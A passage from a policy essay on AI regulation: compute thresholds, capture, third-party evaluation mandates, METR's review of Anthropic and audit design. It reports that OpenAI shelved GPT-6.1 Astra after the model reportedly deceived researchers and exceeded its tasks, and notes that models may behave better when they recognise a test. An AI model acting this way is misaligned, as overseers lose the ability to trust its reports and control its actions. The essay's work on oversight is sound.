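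Suppose the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027, legislators pass it that autumn and it takes effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability will by then have fallen to a sixth of what it was when the department made its recommendation. Because of this delay, the new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect, unless the department had allowed for the expected improvement.

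The European system can, in principle, adapt faster, because the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers can also argue for an exemption, so the system can correct for covering too many models as well as too few. This flexibility is also a risk, because it lets lobbyists concentrate on one office, out of public view. They would find it harder to quietly change a number fixed in a statute.

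The compute threshold in California's law is still 10²⁶. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. In November 2026, an expert report for Governor Newsom proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, not only those above a threshold (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopted these standards, the threshold would matter less, but a start-up with a small model would have more to fear from regulation than it does now.

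The compute line is public, unlike the secret correction in the dispute over Soviet bomb yields, so outsiders can criticise it. But they can't easily check which models fall below it, because developers choose whether to publish how much compute they used. If developers had to report the training compute of every large model, including those below the line, they would have very little extra work, and legislators could see when the line needed to move.

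### Capture, error or convenience

Convenience best explains the original choice of threshold. In 2023 officials needed a measure that they could write down quickly, that developers could calculate in advance and that would not frighten small companies. Compute met all three needs. If capture explained the choice, we would expect a threshold that applied to the advocates' rivals but not to the advocates, whereas the first American threshold applied to hardly anyone.

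Honest error explains part of what followed. Legislators who copied 10²⁶ in 2025 were using a temporary figure from 2023 and could not see the developers' records. Outside estimates were too high, so the law probably looked broader to them than it was. But the experts Newsom convened had told them to plan for change, and SB 53's finding about models behind the frontier shows that legislators understood the problem.

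The best evidence of special-interest influence is the removal of the attorney general's power to update the law. The committee recorded that legislators made this change to satisfy opponents, so there is no need to infer their motive from who benefited. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this goes some way towards showing intent and effect, but it does not show that the public lost out. There was also a respectable reason for the change, since the attorney general enforces the law and many people would object to a prosecutor deciding who is subject to prosecution.

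If this was capture, it was weak and corrosive. Because of the law, California still gets safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections for the largest models. The judgement would change if the Department of Technology recommended a new threshold, the same groups lobbied to block it, and legislators left the number alone while increasingly powerful models fell below it. The rule would then have been diverted repeatedly, with a public record of who asked for it.

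## Evaluation and audit mandates: who tests, who pays and who sees the results

A compute threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, but someone still has to examine them. An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or to have the developer's safety practices audited. Such mandates create business for examiners and can leave the developer with a lot of control over who examines it and what the public learns.

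### Testing a model and auditing a company

To evaluate a model, a tester chooses an ability that could do harm, writes tasks that depend on it, lets the model attempt them with suitable tools, and compares the score with a level set in advance. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most capable models, hired programmers to find out how long its software tasks take a person. One task, speeding up a program that checks trading strategies against past data, took them about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could complete only tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours.

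Scores like these can understate what a model can do. Better tools or more attempts may raise the score, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than in normal use. Finding a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions.

An audit examines the company, and might check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, who could overrule a bad result, and how well it protects unreleased models from theft. METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each developer "as an entity", in addition to testing single models. A company can pass either kind of examination and fail the other. For example, a developer with perfect records can still build a dangerous model.

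Some reviews neither fully support nor reject a developer's claims. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) checked the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence suggested that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, could not automate research in key fields. A pass or fail result alone would not have shown that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion on poor evidence.

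### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has the clearest duty to test. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But the Act does not require outside evaluators, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories promise to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, so Europe has an examiner that developers don't choose.

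California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must explain in a safety framework how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and review the results before release. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments, the results and any role outside evaluators had. Gluck notes that the law refers to "assessments" without naming any test that a developer must run. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), large developers must follow their own frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A promise to test is therefore binding, which gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can.

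The first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

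Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that the other two states dropped. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028.

| Law | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider examine? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including adversarial tests | No, though signatories to the Code promise it, with exceptions |
| SB 53 (California) | It must assess risk under its own framework, with no specified tests | No, but it must disclose any outsiders' role |
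| RAISE Act (New York), as signed | Much the same as California | No, but it must disclose whether it used one |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | It must assess risk | Yes, every year from 2028 |

### Who gains from a mandate

Evaluators gain most directly from a mandate, because it turns a service that developers use voluntarily into one they have to buy. An evaluator who testifies that outside testing is essential may be right, but a legislator should treat the testimony as expert advice from someone who sells the service.

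Developers that already test their models gain too, because their competitors would have to start. The direct cost to a large company is small. METR's most recent assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. If a year of such work costs $400,000, which is only a guess, the assessment was worth about $210,000. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and 4% for one with $5 million. A full audit would cost several times as much, and staff time and delays would add more, but the smaller company's cost as a share of revenue would still be roughly 100 times the larger one's.

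A mandate without a revenue condition could keep newcomers out, but Illinois's applies only to large developers. Among those, it costs least for companies that already keep good records and are used to outside reviewers. Anthropic is one of these companies, so its support for independent evaluation is weak evidence of good faith. The developers that fought mandates in New York and California had an equally clear interest in avoiding the expense and the risk of a bad report.

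A developer gains most if it can choose its examiner, even when every examiner is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any competent examiner has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If an official assigns one examiner, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly hire five who work independently and publish only the most favourable report, the model's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Tobacco companies' selective sharing of research worked in the same way. A rule requiring developers to disclose every examination they commissioned would remove most of the advantage.

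### The Gray Swan dispute

The fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included an accusation of this kind of interest. The final version would have required covered developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks also held shares in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against them.

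The technology site Pirate Wires drew attention to the shareholding in July 2024, about two months after the state senate passed the bill. Critics argued that Hendrycks was promoting a law that would send customers to his company. In response, Hendrycks gave up the shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their motives were as pure.

The critics had a fair point about disclosure. A legislator weighing an audit requirement should have known from the start that the head of a sponsoring organisation owned part of a testing company. The charge that money explained the campaign is much weaker. Hendrycks had organised a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan's public launch. The bill would have covered very few developers. If ten of them had each spent $1 million a year on audits, the market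 would have been worth $10 million a year, and Gray Swan would have had to compete for it. That is a significant sum for a start-up, but much less than investors in the largest AI companies had at stake in the bill.

Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares at a visible cost to himself, which makes an expert's advice more credible. This was better evidence of his motives than a statement of good intentions, though it would have been stronger had it come before the criticism. It removed his financial interest in future audits but not his interest in being proved right about the danger. It also did not change the merits of the audit clause, which would have been weak, whoever owned Gray Swan, if developers could have picked the most lenient auditor available.

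Hendrycks's challenge to the venture capitalists to divest was good rhetoric but an unreasonable test, because a fund can't sell its main investments every time it comments on a bill. Asking both sides to disclose their investments is more practical.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid examiners comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with high potential to pollute to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

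They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for the new system, which ran for two years. The other plants carried on as before. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost of taking measurements.
- A separate technical team returned to a random sample of plants, about one in five, and repeated the auditor's readings.
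- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so differences in skill or character can't easily explain the improvement. More truthful reporting was enough to make plants cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is a modest change relative to how much plants typically differ from one another, which is what a standard deviation measures. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

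The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. A legislature that copied only the random assignment, for example, might see much less benefit. AI is also harder to test than smokestack emissions. A technician can repeat a particulate reading with a standard instrument, but two competent testers can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. AI also lacks the large pool of qualified auditors that Gujarat had.

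These differences matter more for choosing a remedy than for identifying the problem. In any industry, an examiner who must please a client to get the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and vaguer standards make leniency easier to hide. AI evaluators also have reputations to protect, and some take no fee, so it would be wrong to assume that they mislead people as often as the auditors in Gujarat did. No comparable experiment has measured how often they do.

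### METR inside Anthropic

METR avoids the simplest version of this problem because it relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November 2026. The assessment estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

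METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised METR. But the report opens with a warning that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, provided METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

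Without the redacted material, the evidence is much less conclusive. Scores on Anthropic's main index of abilities rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The scores alone could therefore mean that the pace of progress barely changed or that it nearly tripled. METR narrowed this range partly by using evidence that outsiders can't check.

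Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to slow down, and publishing its methods could speed it up. But those methods are also valuable trade secrets. A sincere company and a purely commercial one would have removed much the same passages, so it is hard to infer Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

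METR's verdicts on Anthropic's redactions have varied, which suggests that it does not approve whatever its host does. In an October 2025 review of an earlier report, METR (2025) found the redactions "justified on balance". By March 2026 it was judging them on four criteria: how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons held up, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing passage mattered to a disagreement between them. In November METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

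METR also disputed Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two, but the private version of the same report called it plausible that the figure exceeded two. Readers of the public version alone would not have learned of this difference. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

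All of this is good evidence that METR reached its own conclusions, but it had limited control over what it could examine. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and interviews. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but the company dropped that check midway through the assessment. The cancellation shows that Anthropic could narrow the assessment after it had begun, but not that the answer was embarrassing, since METR had reached no conclusion on the question.

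Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, and one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. METR needs that access to do this kind of work, though it does not depend on Anthropic for money.

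Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report, and urged Congress to subpoena the full evidence. That seems reasonable for a voluntary assessment. If the law required such assessments, the company could not threaten to call them off, and the public could ask for better terms.

Anthropic had already announced wider access in mid-October, two weeks before the assessment ended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but Anthropic can still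 require some redactions.

Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude to large companies. Readers of Accenture's evaluations should know that it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, even though it is far too big to depend on Anthropic.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI's own tests led it to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model expected to be much better at working without human help. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In the tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,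 cheated, and accessed apps*).

Opponents of mandates can fairly cite this case. OpenAI gave up a release that competitors might have exploited, though nobody required it to. A company that tested only to impress regulators would have been more likely to weaken its standard or describe the result in milder terms.

Even so, the case provides almost no evidence about independence. OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing threshold and decided what to announce. Outsiders can't see how far short the model fell or whether an earlier model with similar results went on sale. They know of one model that failed, but not how many passed narrowly, so they can't tell how strict the threshold is.

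In this case, safety also served OpenAI's commercial interest, because customers don't want an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission. A harder case would be a model that does exactly what customers ask, including for the few who want help with a weapon. Withholding that model would reduce sales without improving the product for paying customers.

Disclosure laws would not necessarily have made the results public. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its assessments when it releases a model, but it need not publish them for a model it only uses internally. The state receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public may never see them. A developer can therefore use a model it considers unfit for sale, perhaps to help build the next one, while the public knows only what journalists discover.

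### How the mandates do on the tests

How much a mandate costs its supporters depends mostly on whether they already do the testing, so a company's support or opposition is a poor guide to its good faith. The other criteria are more useful for judging the laws themselves.

The American laws do best on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to report what part outside evaluators played, and anyone who redacts a framework or report must describe what they removed, as far as the reason for removing it allows. This should reveal when a developer uses no outside evaluators, but not necessarily when an evaluator hopes for future contracts or a consulting firm has a sales partnership. A legislature could fix this cheaply by requiring evaluators to publish their own commercial ties.

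People with different stakes agree more about outside evaluation than about most AI rules, but they disagree about making it compulsory. The experts Governor Newsom convened after his veto, many of whom would not have earned anything from third-party evaluation, proposed it as a way to learn more about these models. Legislators in California, New York and Massachusetts still chose to make it optional, while Illinois made it mandatory and a Michigan bill would do the same. Some opponents may honestly believe that the science of testing is too young for a mandate. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expert evaluators and repeatable tests. Hugging Face is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic, so Solaiman has a stake too.

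The Illinois audit requirement is most worrying on the question of whether its details fit the claimed harm. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a company that promised very little will pass. The audit would certify only that the company did what it promised, but customers might take it as proof that the model is safe. The European duty to test fits the harm more closely because it concerns the model's behaviour, but a developer can meet it with tests it designed itself unless the AI Office steps in.

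Others can correct a company's mistake only if someone outside the company keeps the evidence or can demand it. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies for five years, which will help later investigations, but it would help more if a regulator read those copies routinely. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how correction can work. METR published its criticism of the original report together with a second review covering the changes it expected the company to make.

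### Designing a mandate that is harder to capture

No design removes the examiner's dependence on everyone. Taking the choice of examiner away from developers gives it to an official, and lobbyists can work on officials too. The following changes would still reduce the most obvious pressures:

| Design | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the examiner | Shopping for a lenient one | Few qualified examiners, and some poor matches |
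| Developers pay into a common fund | Rewarding a kind report with more work | Officials must set fees, and may set them too low |
| Examiners have a right to models, records and staff | Steering them away from problems | Staff time, delays and a greater risk of leaks |
| Examiners publish, and a regulator reads what the company redacts | Burying bad results | Disputes over secrets, and officials who need training and clearance |
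| A second team repeats some examinations | Careless or false reports | Duplicate work, and developers must preserve old models |

An audit mandate should keep the developer from choosing the examiner or negotiating the fee. A developer that negotiates the fee can reward leniency even when an official assigns the examiner. If the developer chooses the examiner, examiners still compete to be chosen even when a fund pays them.

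Repeat examinations can partly make up for a weak system of assigning examiners. Suppose an examiner could win $200,000 in future business by writing a falsely favorable report. A second team re-examines one case in five and catches a false report half the time, so the chance of being caught is 10%. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make lying unprofitable. Few small nonprofits could survive such a fine, so good examiners might refuse the work. If the developer has no say over future assignments, a false report earns the examiner little or nothing, and a far smaller penalty would be enough.

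Assigning examiners at random is difficult while so few people can do the work. If six organisations can examine a developer, but one sells the developer's products, another invests in it and a third has a senior employee negotiating for a job there, only three remain, and they may already be busy. A regulator could begin with a panel of approved examiners, assign them at random within each specialty, and bar them from working for the developer for a year or two afterwards. The bar would reduce the examiners' income and make it harder to recruit people who want to move between evaluation and industry.

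Developers share less when they fear publication. An examiner that promises secrecy will get more access but convince fewer people. METR got a great deal of access partly because Anthropic could redact its report. Giving a regulator the full version could ease this conflict, since the company would not be handing its methods to competitors, though it would also make the regulator a very attractive target for spies. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it could compare the regulator's reading with the examiner's.

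Governments can also do the testing themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for such access, according to CSIS. A public tester doesn't rely on fees from developers, and it can see classified information about weapons that a nonprofit can't. But it depends on a government that may want its country's companies to win, and developers can withdraw from a voluntary system. The Atomic Energy Commission shows the risk of having one agency both develop a technology and vouch for its safety, since it developed nuclear weapons and also told the public that testing them was safe.

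Lawmakers could make some improvements before more examiners are available. A law could require developers to register every outside examination and its planned scope before it begins, and to explain any check they later cancel. It could also give every examiner the right, which METR had, to disclose that a company redacted something important. These rules would add little work for an honest developer, so resistance to them would reveal more about motives than a general objection to audits would. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so there is time to see which large developers ask to keep choosing their own auditors.
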